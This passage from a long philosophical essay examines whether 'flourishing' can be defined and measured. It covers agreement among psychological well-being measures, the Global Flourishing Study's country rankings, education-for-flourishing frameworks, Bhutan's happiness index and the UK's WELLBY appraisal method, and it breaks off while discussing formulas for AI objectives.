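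The sceptic is right about this, but people use judgements about cases to build definitions as well as to reject them. Linguists write grammars by asking speakers which sentences sound wrong, and even an unfinished grammar has content. The comparison is least helpful where people's judgements differ. Speakers mostly agree about which sentences sound wrong, but a hedonist sees nothing absurd in a future full of happiness machines. Collecting judgements won't produce a definition that she and her opponent both accept unless one of them changes their mind.

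Our judgements about populations are also less trustworthy than our judgements about single lives. The impossibility theorems prove that at least one of the principles people find convincing is false. Zuber and colleagues report that Parfit later called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible. But nobody has a comparably strong argument that the servant's life is going well. The belief that it is going badly conflicts with some theories of well-being, but not with other beliefs that most people hold just as firmly. So it is reasonable to reject a definition because it gets her case wrong, and to be more cautious about rejecting one because of what it implies about the 1,000 billion.

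For some purposes, recognising errors may be enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining from an incomplete objective if she revises it often enough to include whatever matters most at the time. When the council reaches (5, 5, 2), a little more effort adds about 0.35 per unit if spent on friendship and 0.22 if spent on health or schooling. The council can see from this that friendship should be in next year's measure, without having a complete definition of flourishing. But the method works only if the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. It also depends on somebody noticing that friendship has become scarce when the town has lost only 0.11 of its 6 units of value and every published figure has improved.

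## Whether different measures of flourishing agree

A measure designed by someone with a different idea of flourishing might have shown the council that friendship was disappearing. Psychologists have produced many such measures, so we can check whether they classify the same people as flourishing. If they do, that is some evidence that flourishing is a single thing and that the measures track it.

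### Four definitions in one survey

Hone, Jarden and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring flourishing*, applied four definitions to one survey of 10,009 adults in New Zealand. The definitions came from Corey Keyes, from Felicia Huppert and Timothy So, from Ed Diener's group and from Martin Seligman. All four define flourishing as a high level of self-reported well-being and include relationships, engagement and a sense of meaning or purpose. They differ in what else they include and in how well a person has to do to count as flourishing.

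| Definition | What a person needs in order to flourish | Share flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| Huppert and So | Positive emotion, four of five "positive characteristics" and three of four kinds of "positive functioning" | 24% |
| Keyes | One of three signs of emotional well-being and six of ten signs of psychological and social well-being | 39% |
| Diener | An average of at least 6 out of 7 on eight statements | 41% |
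| Seligman | Four of the five PERMA elements | 47% |

Almost twice as many New Zealanders flourish on Seligman's definition as on Huppert and So's. Hone and colleagues also calculated how many people each pair of definitions classified the same way. We can compare their results with the agreement expected by chance and the maximum agreement possible, both of which follow from the shares above. Two unrelated definitions would agree about half the time, and two definitions that class different numbers of people as flourishing cannot agree about everyone.

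| Pair | Agreement by luck | Agreement found | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyes and Seligman | 51% | 81% | 92% |
| Diener and Seligman | 51% | 80% | 94% |
| Keyes and Huppert–So | 56% | 78% | 85% |
| Keyes and Diener | 52% | 77% | 98% |
| Diener and Huppert–So | 55% | 75% | 83% |
| Seligman and Huppert–So | 52% | 74% | 77% |

The last pair agrees least often but comes closest to its maximum. The figures imply that more than nine in ten of the people who flourish on Huppert and So's definition also flourish on Seligman's, so the two definitions mostly differ in how strict they are. Keyes's and Diener's definitions differ more seriously. They class almost the same share of people as flourishing, but more than a quarter of those who flourish on either definition do not flourish on the other.

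The shares also depend on decisions that Hone and colleagues had to make. Diener's eight statements and Seligman's questionnaire had no published cutoff for flourishing, and Seligman's colleagues prefer to report five separate scores. The survey lacked some of Keyes's questions, so Hone and colleagues used the closest substitutes. For calmness, they counted anyone who had felt calm at least "some of the time" in the past week.

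Huppert and So originally set some of their pass marks based on how Europeans had answered, which makes one person's flourishing depend on how well other people are doing. If everyone else in the country became happier, the retired teacher might stop flourishing although nothing in her life had changed. Few people would accept this as a definition, though it may be a convenient way to sort survey data.

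### Feeling good and functioning well

A pass mark doesn't distinguish someone who just fails from someone who fails badly, so psychologists also compare scores directly. Many of them distinguish hedonic well-being, which is feeling good and being satisfied with life, from eudaimonic well-being, which includes meaning, growth and good relationships. Disabato and colleagues tested this distinction in 2016 on 7,617 people from seven regions of the world. The correlation between the two kinds of well-being was above 0.90 in every region, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly.

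*Measuring well-being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017) then compared PERMA with Diener's older model of subjective well-being, which combines life satisfaction, good feelings and few bad ones. The researchers surveyed 517 American adults online. The estimated latent correlation between the two models, which allows for random error in people's answers, was 0.98. Both models include good feelings, but the correlation was still 0.95 when the researchers left happiness and positive emotion out of both. They also looked for people who did well on one model and badly on the other, but found only three groups, whose scores were high, medium or low on everything.

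*Revisiting the Empirical Distinction Between Hedonic and Eudaimonic Aspects of Well-Being* (Joshanloo, 2015) argues that the usual statistical method exaggerates such correlations. The method assumes that each question reflects only one kind of well-being. If an answer about life satisfaction also partly reflects a sense of purpose, the method can account for this only by raising the estimated correlation between the two kinds. Joshanloo used a method that lets every question reflect every kind. Goodman and colleagues report that he found correlations of only 0.36 to 0.60 between subjective, psychological and social well-being.

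Goodman and colleagues tried this method on their own data and still got a correlation of 0.85. But it grouped the questions about relationships with those about happiness and satisfaction, and put engagement, meaning and accomplishment in a second group. These two groups do not match PERMA and subjective well-being. Goodman and colleagues think both methods have weaknesses and researchers should use both. The correlation therefore depends on the method and on which models researchers compare, and 0.98 is at the top of the range.

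If the underlying scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.98 means that about 6% of people are above average on one kind of well-being and below average on the other. At 0.85 the figure is about 18%, and at 0.60 it is about 30%.

Two things can be different even if their correlation is 0.98. People with long left legs almost always have long right legs, but a person can lose one leg and keep the other. The joyless surgeon would score high on meaning and accomplishment and low on happiness. A high correlation shows that people like her are rare, but it does not settle whether she flourishes, and a hedonist and a follower of Aristotle may disagree about that.

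Goodman and colleagues accept a version of this point. They claim that different models produce similar totals, not that meaning and good feeling are the same thing. The correlations between their eight scores averaged 0.61, and the correlation between engagement and life satisfaction was only 0.38. They also ask why PERMA has these five elements and not others. A review of 99 questionnaires had found 196 aspects of well-being, which could be combined into about 2.3 billion lists of five. If many of those lists would give similar totals, a high correlation with an established measure is no reason to prefer any one of them.

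All these scores come from people describing themselves. Someone who is in a good mood, or who tends to choose high numbers, will score higher on every questionnaire. Goodman and colleagues knew of only one study in which other people described the participants, and it also found no separate types of well-being.

### The order of countries

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of the largest survey of flourishing so far, from 202,898 adults in 22 countries and territories. The polling company Gallup recruited a sample meant to represent the adult population of each country and questioned most participants in 2023. It planned to question the same people again every year until 2027.

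The flourishing score is the average of the answers to the twelve Harvard questions. VanderWeele and colleagues say that it is only an average and that the choice of items is somewhat arbitrary. They take no position on whether money is part of flourishing or a cause of it, so they also give the average without the two questions about money. The table shows nine of the countries, with their ranks among all 22 in brackets.

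| Country | Without money questions | With money questions |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 (1st) | 8.10 (1st) |
| Mexico | 8.19 (2nd) | 7.64 (4th) |
| Philippines | 8.11 (3rd) | 7.71 (3rd) |
| Israel | 8.00 (4th) | 7.87 (2nd) |
| India | 7.43 (12th) | 6.87 (19th) |
| United States | 7.18 (15th) | 7.11 (12th) |
| Sweden | 7.04 (18th) | 7.10 (13th) |
| United Kingdom | 6.88 (20th) | 6.79 (20th) |
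| Japan | 5.93 (22nd) | 5.89 (22nd) |

This order is very different from the World Happiness Report's, which Finland led in 2026 for the ninth year in a row. The report uses Cantril's ladder, a single question in which people imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and say which step they are on. Finland was not in the Global Flourishing Study, but Sweden was, and it does well on the ladder and much less well on the twelve questions.

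Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*, used the same data to compare how well the ladder and a question about satisfaction with life as a whole match the rest of the index. Life satisfaction had the higher average correlation with the other eleven questions in all 22 countries. They recommend it over the ladder, and cite earlier research in which people who answered the ladder question thought mainly about money and status. They had expected the ladder to match the money questions better, but life satisfaction matched them better in 14 of the 22 countries.

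The recommendation depends on treating the Harvard questions as the right standard. Life satisfaction is itself one of the twelve questions, and someone who thinks that flourishing consists mostly of health and income could use the same results to criticise the index. Padgett and colleagues also note that interviewers introduced all the questions with a picture of a ladder, so the comparison does not show how the life satisfaction question performs without that picture.

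Their figures also suggest that answers to the twelve questions are much more strongly correlated in some countries than in others. The average correlation of life satisfaction with the other eleven was 0.72 in Hong Kong but 0.24 in Kenya. Perhaps the parts of a good life go together less often in Kenya, so that many people there have good friends but poor health, or the reverse. Or people in Hong Kong may be more inclined to give similar answers to every question. *Validating the Korean versions of the flourish index* (2026), which tested the questions on 1,217 adults, found that happiness, mental health and meaning clustered closely, and concluded that the index measures more than one thing.

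### A discovery about rich countries or an artefact

VanderWeele and colleagues think the surprising order partly reflects real differences between countries. People in rich countries tend to report more financial security and place themselves higher on the ladder, but they often report less meaning, weaker relationships and less willingness to help others. Earlier research also found that average meaning is lower in countries with a higher income per person. If this is right, governments that watch only income and the ladder may miss real losses.

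They also suggest that the decline of religion in richer countries may explain much of the difference. People who attend services more than once a week average 7.67, and people who never attend average 6.86. That gap of 0.81 points is much smaller than the 2.21 points between Indonesia and Japan. The attendance gap also varies by country, from 0.15 in India to 2.33 in Hong Kong. VanderWeele and colleagues say their data cannot settle the matter.

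Alternatively, the order may be an artefact of how people answer. VanderWeele and colleagues warn that translation, the season and the way people read a scale may all affect the averages, and they ask readers not to treat the order as a ranking. In Israel, some people answered before the war that began on 7 October 2023 and others afterwards. Even on a single questionnaire, results can differ widely between neighbouring countries. Hone and colleagues cite studies in which 8% of adults in South Korea and 44% in China met Keyes's standard for flourishing.

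People in Japan may prefer the middle of a scale, which would lower their average for reasons unrelated to how well they live. VanderWeele and colleagues report that Japan also did badly on yes-or-no questions, so this preference cannot be the whole explanation. But Japanese respondents may also be more modest, which would affect yes-or-no answers too. A conscientious person might hesitate more than a complacent one to claim that she always acts to promote good.

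Britain ranks 20th overall, but it does better on self-reported volunteering and charitable giving than on almost anything else in the survey. Mexico ranks near the top overall, but charitable giving is one of its weakest points. These results suggest that a country can have a high average on the twelve questions without doing well on everything people count as living well. They don't show that the British have better characters, because giving is easier for people with money.

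Researchers need measurement invariance to compare averages between countries. In its weakest form, the questions fall into the same groups in every country. In a stronger form, an equal improvement in people's lives also raises their answers by the same amount everywhere. In the strongest form, two people who are doing equally well give the same answers wherever they live. Without this, a Mexican average of 8 and a Swedish average of 7 might describe equally good lives.

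Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele (2019), in *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings*, tested the index on 8,873 people in the United States, China, Sri Lanka, Cambodia and Mexico, and found the first two forms of invariance and part of the third. This is encouraging, but the five countries did not include Indonesia or Japan, which ranked first and last in the larger study. In that study, VanderWeele and colleagues did not assume invariance but analysed each country separately and then combined the results, so their findings about marriage or religion within a country are more reliable than their ranking of countries by average score.

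Some difficulties would remain even if the translation were perfect. The introduction to the questions described 10 as the best state "that you would want", so the contented servant could truthfully give herself a 10. If people in one country hope for less than people in another, their averages may be higher for that reason alone. Statisticians may call this a difference in how people use the scale, but it is also the problem of adaptive preferences. A satisfaction theorist would deny that it is an error.

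The choice of domains matters for only some countries. We can work out from the two averages that Sweden scores about 7.4 on the money questions and India about 4.1. Sweden ranks above India if money counts for more than about a tenth of the total, but it ranks above Indonesia only if money counts for more than half.

Following the same people over time should help, because a woman who compares her life this year with last year uses the same language and probably much the same standard. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey's second round, in which Gallup reached 62% of the original participants. The survey now includes mainland China, but it kept only 38% of its participants in Indonesia and 24% in Hong Kong, compared with 84% in the United States. Researchers can give more weight to remaining participants who resemble those who dropped out. That works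 only if they know why people dropped out, and someone whose life has collapsed may be especially hard to reach.

### Asking people what the word means

Hone and colleagues noticed that nobody had compared the four definitions with what ordinary people mean by flourishing, and they proposed a study to do so. Sarah Willen, an anthropologist at the University of Connecticut, later criticised the field as a whole. VanderWeele (2023) summarises her criticism and replies to it in *A Critical Look at Flourishing*. He accepts that researchers have relied too much on numbers and too little on conversations about what flourishing is like and what prevents it. He also accepts that they have paid too little attention to other cultures, injustice and the experience of minorities. He concedes that Western ideas shaped even the questions of the Global Flourishing Study, and that balance and harmony may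 matter more in East Asia than the usual measures reflect.

Critics of VanderWeele's questions about character fear that the questions are paternalistic, that ideas of good character differ between cultures, and that researchers will blame poor people's troubles on their character. VanderWeele replies that societies everywhere value courage, wisdom and justice, and that hardly anyone would say they want to be cowardly, foolish and unjust. He adds that randomised trials have shown that people can learn gratitude, patience and forgiveness.

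The trials are a fair answer to anyone who thinks that character cannot change. The argument from agreement is weaker, because everyone may want to be just while disagreeing about what justice requires, as with eudaimonia. VanderWeele admits that people understand the virtues differently. The value of courage also does not show that people can rate their own courage accurately, and cowards may be among the worst judges of theirs.

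Willen's criticism also applies to the correlations. If the same small group of Western academics chose the questions for every measure, the measures agree partly because those academics share an education. People with experience of financial hardship helped to write the Turn2us model, so a measure based on it would be a more independent check on the Harvard index than another psychologist's questionnaire.

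### What agreement would prove

Measures of flourishing could agree closely without showing what flourishing is. For comparison, the readings of mercury and alcohol thermometers rise together on a hot day. That is good evidence that both thermometers respond to the same thing, but people relied on thermometers long before they knew that temperature has to do with the motion of molecules.

Agreement would still count against the claim that "flourishing" is an empty word, since we would not expect measures of nothing to pick out the same people. A sceptic can reply that the questionnaires may all be measuring cheerfulness, or a habit of speaking well of one's life. This is plausible as long as every measure relies on self-reports. It would be much less plausible if friends' descriptions and records of what people do gave similar results, although even then the measures might all be picking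 up a cause of flourishing rather than flourishing itself.

Agreement between measures would not favour one definition of flourishing over another. A hedonist can explain a correlation of 0.98 between good feeling and meaning by saying that a sense of purpose makes people happy. A list theorist can say that both are good in themselves and tend to occur together. If well-being is a network of causes that sustain one another, as Michael Bishop thinks, we should expect such correlations.

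Disagreement between measures is equally hard to interpret. Much of the difference between Seligman's measure and Huppert and So's comes from where they set the threshold for flourishing, and a vague word allows more than one threshold. If flourishing has several constituents, measures that emphasise different ones should sometimes disagree. The Global Flourishing Study found that sense of purpose tends to rise with age while physical health declines, so whether the old flourish more than the young depends on how much weight purpose and health are given.

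Philosophers can learn the most from people on whom the measures disagree. Researchers could look for people with the surgeon's pattern of scores, or for contented people with very little freedom, and interview them at length. The interviews might show that the surgeon is less joyless than her answers suggest, or that the servant is less content. If they confirmed both descriptions, someone would still have to argue about which measure was right.

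## Whether the term can guide public policy

Governments have to write curricula and set budgets before anyone settles which measure of flourishing is right. Some of them, and some of the international bodies that advise them, now name flourishing or happiness as their goal. We can test whether that goal guides a particular decision by asking whether they would have made the same decision without it. The goal makes a difference if a ministry drops an exam because of its effect on pupils' lives, but not if the ministry only adds the words "for human flourishing" to last year's curriculum.

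### Schools and the charge of emptiness

People who want education to aim at flourishing mostly use the word to oppose a rival aim. In *Education for a Flourishing Life*, the philosopher Harry Brighouse quotes a pamphlet in which the British Labour Party, just before it won the 1997 election, argued that a high-wage economy depends on "skilling our people". This is the human capital view, that schools exist mainly to produce skills that raise output and wages. Brighouse replies that economic growth matters only to the extent that it helps people flourish.

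A minister who accepts his reply can no longer defend a curriculum by pointing to economic growth alone. But the reply needs only the premise that money is a means to other things, which Aristotle's condition of finality already supplies. Brighouse could have written "a good life" instead of "flourishing" and made the same case. Supporters know this is a weakness. Kristjánsson (2016), in *Recent work on flourishing as the aim of education*, reports that John White, one of the best-known supporters, worried that people would see the ideal as a "bland statement of the obvious".

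David Carr, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the problem is worse than blandness. In 2021 he examined the formal features of the concept and concluded that flourishing, along with the talk of virtues and role models that often goes with it, does not clarify any significant educational question. Cases that fit his criticism are easy to find. Suppose a head teacher has one free hour a week and must choose between Latin and cookery. If she is advised to choose whichever helps the pupils flourish, she learns only that she should choose the better one, which she was already trying to do.

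Carr's charge is strongest against the bare concept, and supporters can answer that they offer conceptions too. *Flourishing as an Aim of Medical Education* quotes one from Michael Reiss and John White, who describe a flourishing life as "autonomous, whole-hearted and successful engagement in worthwhile relationships, activities, and experiences". This helps the head teacher a little, since "autonomous" is a reason to let the pupils choose between the two subjects, and "whole-hearted" is a reason to drop a subject that bores all of them. But it doesn't tell her whether Latin is more worthwhile than cookery, because it uses "worthwhile" without explaining it.

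Eri Mountbatten-O'Malley, writing in Diplomatic Courier, agrees with Carr that flourishing as an aim is too vague to mean anything, but he objects mainly to treating it as an aim at all. He draws on the philosopher Paul Standish, who asked whether education must have aims and linked the demand for them to managers' habits of planning and measuring performance. Mountbatten-O'Malley expects flourishing to become another performance indicator once it is an official aim. He would keep it as a core value, a reason teachers do their work and not a result they have to deliver. He also thinks critics of human capital are too glib, because schools do have to prepare people for jobs.

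His two complaints are in tension. An aim with no content cannot distort what a school does, because nobody can tell whether the school has met it. The distortion starts when somebody gives the aim content by writing a questionnaire and attaching rewards to the scores. His distinction between a value and an aim makes one practical difference, which is that a school has to report its progress towards an aim but not towards a value. Not having to report protects teachers from bad indicators, but it also makes it easy for a school to praise flourishing without changing anything.

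### What schools can properly develop

In a 2024 reply to the critics in the *Journal of Philosophy of Education*, Kristjánsson and VanderWeele compare flourishing with health, which can also be defined too broadly or too narrowly. The World Health Organization's 1948 definition, for example, includes "complete physical, mental and social well-being", which would make a hospital responsible for its patients' loneliness. But if health is only the absence of disease, a physiotherapist who makes a frail man stronger has not improved his health. Few people conclude from this that medicine has no aim. Doctors treat the part of health they know how to treat, and other people look after the rest.

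The analogy with health gives good reason to think that a broad aim can be useful. Two doctors who disagree about the meaning of "health" will usually agree that a broken leg needs setting, and two teachers will agree that a ten-year-old who cannot read needs help. But teachers, parents and ministers also argue about whether pupils should spend an hour on Latin or cookery, and the analogy gives no reason to expect agreement on questions like that.

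Kristjánsson and VanderWeele then narrow the aim. Their proposal, which VanderWeele (2025) sets out in *Education for Flourishing*, is that schools should develop knowledge and understanding, together with the skills and intellectual virtues that these require. Schools should also promote other aspects of flourishing, but only those on which people can reach broad consensus and which teachers have the time, resources, skills and willingness to address.

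This version excludes longer parental leave, which might well help children flourish but is not a school's job. It allows a small religious school to teach prayer as part of a good life if its families agree on that, but it probably does not allow a large state school to do so. VanderWeele expects consensus on all six domains of the Harvard questionnaire, so lessons in nutrition or household budgeting could qualify.

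Most of these exclusions come from the two restrictions, to what people agree on and to what teachers can do. A school can change the second. If it trains its staff to teach mindfulness, mindfulness comes within scope, so the school cannot use the statement to decide whether to pay for the training. VanderWeele calls this restriction partly aspirational for that reason. He admits that well-being and academic work can compete for time and money, but answers that research generally finds they reinforce each other. Even if they do, the head teacher has only one free hour, and it may do more for well-being than for academic work, or the reverse.

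### The UNESCO and OECD frameworks

The first large international report to build on the idea was *Reimagining Education* (2022), from UNESCO MGIEP, a UNESCO institute in New Delhi. According to *A new education agenda*, a later article about the project, the working definition came from a literature review and discussions among the report's authors. It starts from the premise that human beings are social and emotional, so education must attend to relationships as well as academic growth. It also appeals to Article 26 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which, on the article's reading, says that education should enable people to develop their full potential. "Full potential" raises the problem of the girl who could become either a pianist or a rower. The report was also not binding. *Summary for Decision Makers, Reimagining Education* (Duraiappah, van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2022)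 states that the opinions are the authors' own and do not commit UNESCO.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has more influence over schools because it runs PISA, the international tests of fifteen-year-olds by which many governments judge themselves. In 2020 it began discussions with some of the school systems that do best in PISA. Pupils in several of them, including Singapore, Finland and Estonia, were reporting more stress and anxiety despite their good results. Michael Stevenson's *Education for Human Flourishing* (2022) reports that the countries broadly agreed that education should support flourishing, and that the next phase was meant to guide the long-term direction of PISA. In a 2024 draft, the OECD was still asking what exactly "Education for Human Flourishing" means.

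The 2025 framework, the OECD's *Education for Human Flourishing*, lists five competencies that schools should develop: adaptive problem-solving, ethical competence, and the abilities to understand, appreciate and act in the world. "Acting in the world" covers paid work but also art, sport, music and volunteering. The OECD says people will need these competencies to flourish over a lifetime, which makes them causes of flourishing, or at most parts of it. A pupil could have all five and still grow up to be like the joyless surgeon. West Virginia University's *Both/And* describes the framework's aims as happiness, strong relationships, purpose and accomplishment, which are much closer to the lists of goods that philosophers and psychologists have drawn up.

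Other organisations want schools and parents to look at different things. Education Next's *Is Flourishing a Fad or the Real Deal?* compares the OECD's competencies, Harvard's six domains and the definition used by the Center for Teen Flourishing, an American charity. One of the article's two authors co-founded the charity, and the other is a senior fellow there. The charity counts the hours that teenagers spend between 3 p.m. and 3 a.m. on activities such as seeing friends, exercise, reading for pleasure and part-time work.

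A sixteen-year-old might reason well about ethics, solve hard problems and run a campaign to clean up the local river, yet be unhappy, have no close friends and spend most evenings on her phone. Someone using the OECD's competencies would see that she does well and might leave her alone. Someone using the Harvard questions would see that she does badly and suggest help with her mood and friendships. The charity would want her to be more active and would suggest a sports club. All three responses count as education for flourishing, so a policy that only calls for education for flourishing leaves open which one she gets.

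If PISA started to test ethical competence, governments that compete for places in its tables would probably change what they teach. The OECD therefore has a way to turn its definition into policy decisions, and the details of the measures will matter more than the opening pages of its framework. It commissioned Harvard's program to write a framework for choosing such measures. In *Metrics for education for flourishing*, VanderWeele and Hinton (2024) recommend that school systems look together at how pupils are doing now, what they achieve academically, and their social, emotional and character-related capacities.

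VanderWeele and Hinton warn against targeting something only because it predicts a good outcome. Doctors noticed that patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so companies developed drugs that suppressed the irregularity, and American regulators approved them. Later trials found that the drugs also killed people, and they may have killed as many as 50,000. A school would make the same mistake if it gave every pupil a smartphone because pupils who already owned one did better.

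One proposal is that a measure must concern something that causes later flourishing and that schools can change. Harvard's questionnaire for children aged nine to eleven asks whether the child's family has enough money to live a good life. Schools can't change how much money a family has, so under this proposal the answer is a poor basis for judging a school, though it may help a teacher notice a child who needs free lunches.

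Kristjánsson, a longtime supporter of the movement, is unsure how much it will achieve. In *The Shift Towards Flourishing in Education* (2026), he asks whether the concept is becoming too broad to be precise, and what effect it will have in schools if the reports are ignored. He describes two ways of taking it seriously. Teachers could keep the present subjects and use them to explore purpose and inspire awe, or schools could follow John White and replace the subject timetable with themes such as climate change, health, and war and peace. A ministry that accepted flourishing as its aim could do either. Kristjánsson gives no example of a country that has yet done either because of the new aim, so for now there is better evidence that education documents have changed than that lessons have.

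### Bhutan's index

Bhutan has gone further and adopted a definition it can measure. Its fourth king said in the 1970s that Gross National Happiness mattered more than gross national product, and its 2008 constitution directs the state to promote the conditions for it. "Happiness" here is much closer to flourishing than to a mood. The official index covers nine domains: psychological well-being, health, education, time use, culture, good governance, community vitality, ecology and living standards.

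The designers divided the domains into 33 indicators and gave each indicator a sufficiency cut-off. In the 2010 version, for instance, a person had enough sleep at eight hours a night and enough income at one and a half times the poverty line. More than enough earns no extra credit. The nine domains have equal weight, and a person counts as happy if she has enough in about two-thirds of the weighted indicators. Everyone else is "not yet happy", and the index is

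1 − (share of people not yet happy × their average shortfall),

where a person's shortfall is the proportion of the weighted indicators in which she does not have enough.

Suppose a village has ten people and, for simplicity, each of them either has enough in a whole domain or does not. Six are happy. Three of the others lack four domains each and the fourth lacks six, so together they lack 18 out of a possible 36, an average shortfall of 50%. The village can afford to supply one missing domain to one person.

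| Who gains a domain | Share not yet happy | Average shortfall | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Someone who lacks four | 30% | 52% | 0.84 |
| The person who lacks six | 40% | 47% | 0.81 |

Helping the person just below the line for counting as happy raises the index four times as much as helping the person who is worst off. Once someone crosses that line, the three domains she still lacks no longer affect the index. A villager could be ill, poor and miserable and still count as happy if she had enough in the other six domains. If a villager who had enough in every domain lost all her ties to the community, the index would not change.

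These results are unattractive, but anyone can work them out from the published rules and propose better rules, which nobody could do with "all aspects of a person's life are good". The 2022 national survey gave an index of 0.781, up from 0.743 in 2010 and 0.756 in 2015, and classed 48.1% of people as happy. These figures imply that the rest fell short in about 42% of the weighted indicators.

Some of the content is contentious. The culture domain includes *driglam namzha*, a traditional code of dress and conduct that the government began to enforce in public in the late 1980s. By the early 1990s, about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people had fled Bhutan or been expelled. A family that valued a different culture might reasonably object to this item, and a survey of Bhutan's residents excludes those who had to leave.

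### Whether screening changed anything

The better evidence that Bhutan's index guides policy is a screening tool that officials have used on new policies. They rate a proposal's likely effect on each of some two dozen factors, such as stress, equality and pollution. A harmful effect scores 1, an uncertain one 2, no effect 3 and a beneficial one 4, and the proposal needs an average of at least 3. Many of the policies for which people praise Bhutan do not show that the index guides anything. For example, the constitution requires at least 60% of the land to stay under forest forever, but a country could adopt that rule to protect its rivers or attract tourists, without any theory of happiness.

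This scoring is cautious, because it takes two beneficial effects to offset each harmful one and one to offset each uncertain one. It also lets gains in one area offset losses in another, which the index mostly does not allow, so a policy that pollutes a valley can pass if it reduces stress and improves equality.

The best-known case is Bhutan's decision on whether to join the World Trade Organization. As the story is usually told, 19 of 24 officials favoured joining before they applied the tool, and 19 of 24 opposed it afterwards. Bhutan did not join at the time. If the account is accurate, the officials changed their decision rather than just describing it in new terms. We can't be sure that a concern for happiness changed their minds. A tool that makes officials consider two dozen possible side effects, and penalises every uncertain one, would make most large and unpredictable changes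 look worse, even if it didn't mention happiness.

One reversal is also weak evidence for a system of government. To judge how much the tool usually affects decisions, we would need to know how many proposals failed, how many came back with changes, and whether officials would have rejected the same proposals without it. In 2022 the government dissolved the commission that had run the screening and divided its work among other offices.

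### One scale instead of a broad word

The United Kingdom has a method that avoids the word "flourishing". In 2021 the Treasury issued well-being guidance to supplement its *Green Book*, the manual officials use to appraise public spending. The guidance uses a unit called the WELLBY, defined as one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. It values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure comes from treating a year in full health, which officials valued at £70,000, as worth seven points of satisfaction. The upper figure comes from research on how much extra income raises satisfaction.

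Suppose a council can pay either for volunteers to visit 200 lonely pensioners or for a better bus service that 4,000 people will use. If the visits raise each pensioner's satisfaction by half a point for a year, they produce 100 WELLBYs, worth £1.3 million. If the buses raise each passenger's satisfaction by 0.02 points for a year, they produce 80 WELLBYs, worth £1.04 million. At equal cost, the council should pay for the visits, and a councillor who disagrees has to challenge a number or the method. The price of a WELLBY doesn't affect this choice, but it would if the council were comparing the visits with a road that saves drivers time.

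A policy's effect on satisfaction may be hard to measure. People's answers to the satisfaction question typically vary with a standard deviation of about 2 points. At the usual significance level, a randomised trial needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of half a point, and about 157,000 in each group for a gain of 0.02 points. Estimates of small benefits spread over many people therefore tend to rest on modelling and assumptions.

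The method also has the problems of the satisfaction theory. The contented servant who may not leave the house loses no WELLBYs by being confined, and a campaign that taught her to resent it would count as harmful. Someone who thinks freedom matters in itself has to add it to the appraisal separately. Bhutan's index, which covers governance, health and education as well as people's feelings, could reflect more of what is wrong with her life.

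The two methods also differ in how they treat people who are already doing well. One counts a rise from 9 to 9.5 the same as a rise from 3 to 3.5, unless analysts add weights. The other, Bhutan's index, gives no credit for improving the lives of people who already count as happy. Many people would prefer to give more weight to those who are worse off without ignoring everyone else. To choose a rule, a government needs a view about fairness, which it cannot get from a definition of an individual's good.

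### Agreement on a word

A broad term makes it easier for people with different reasons to work together. The Jubilee Centre's 2023 statement on flourishing in schools carries the names of 19 people, including a Dominican friar, a positive psychologist, a headmaster and a UNICEF official. They acknowledge that they do not fully agree on what flourishing consists in. But they agreed on a list of ten things that any usable account of flourishing as an educational aim must do, such as guiding the training of teachers, making room for awe and beauty, and giving schools practical ways to check progress. Common Good's *What Does Human Character Have to Do with Human Flourishing?* points out that people also disagree about freedom, justice and equality, and that politics consists largely of such arguments.

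The history of the word "freedom" offers a fair defence of using "flourishing" in policy. "Freedom" has guided policy for centuries without an agreed definition, partly because people fought over particular freedoms and wrote the results into law. Similarly, the French philosopher Jacques Maritain said that in the work preceding the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, people with opposed ideologies agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why. They could agree on something as definite as Article 26's demand for free and compulsory elementary education, even if one had God in mind and another the working class.

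People who agree that flourishing is the goal often differ about what to do, as John White differs from a teacher who wants to keep history and physics on the timetable. Their shared word hides the disagreement until someone has to commit money or time to one side. A charity can reveal some of these disagreements early by writing a definition with the people it serves, but a ministry has to satisfy many more people and has a motive to stay general. If a minister promises a curriculum for flourishing with more music, more sport and as much mathematics as before, parents still need to ask which lessons will be cut or how much longer the school day will be.

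## Whether the term can guide the objectives of AI systems

A minister can promise a curriculum for flourishing and leave teachers to work out what that means. People who build AI systems often have to define the word more precisely, but how precisely depends on how they use it. Some propose that a system maximise flourishing as a quantity, which requires a formula with every weight specified. Others use the term to organise a rubric, a list of criteria for grading a system's answers. A rubric can be incomplete and still useful, as long as nobody mistakes the grade for flourishing itself. A developer can also put the word into written instructions and rely on the system to interpret it, much as an employer tells a receptionist to be welcoming.

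### A quantity to maximise

In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) give an explicit formula. They object that companies judge AI by adoption, engagement, productivity and profit, none of which shows whether AI makes anyone's life better. They start from VanderWeele's definition and divide flourishing into six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Unlike the Harvard domains, these include the state of the natural world, and character falls mainly under spiritual well-being.

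Each person's flourishing, Fᵢ, is some function of the six dimensions. Aggregate flourishing for N people is

F = ω₁F₁ + ω₂F₂ + … + ω_N F_N,

where each ω is the weight given to one person, so that a government can count the badly off for more. Ruan and colleagues then give what they call an expanded form:

F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW.

The letters stand for the six dimensions, and the six weights add up to 1. These weights belong to dimensions, whereas those in the first formula belong to people, so this formula is not an expansion of the first. The two are compatible if each person's flourishing is a weighted average of her six scores, but then somebody has to choose both sets of weights. If the weights for people add up to 1, F is an average, but if everyone has a weight of 1, F is a total that grows with the population, and it leads to the repugnant conclusion.

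"Return on Flourishing" is the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent:

RoF = (Fₜ₊₁ − Fₜ) / Cₜ.

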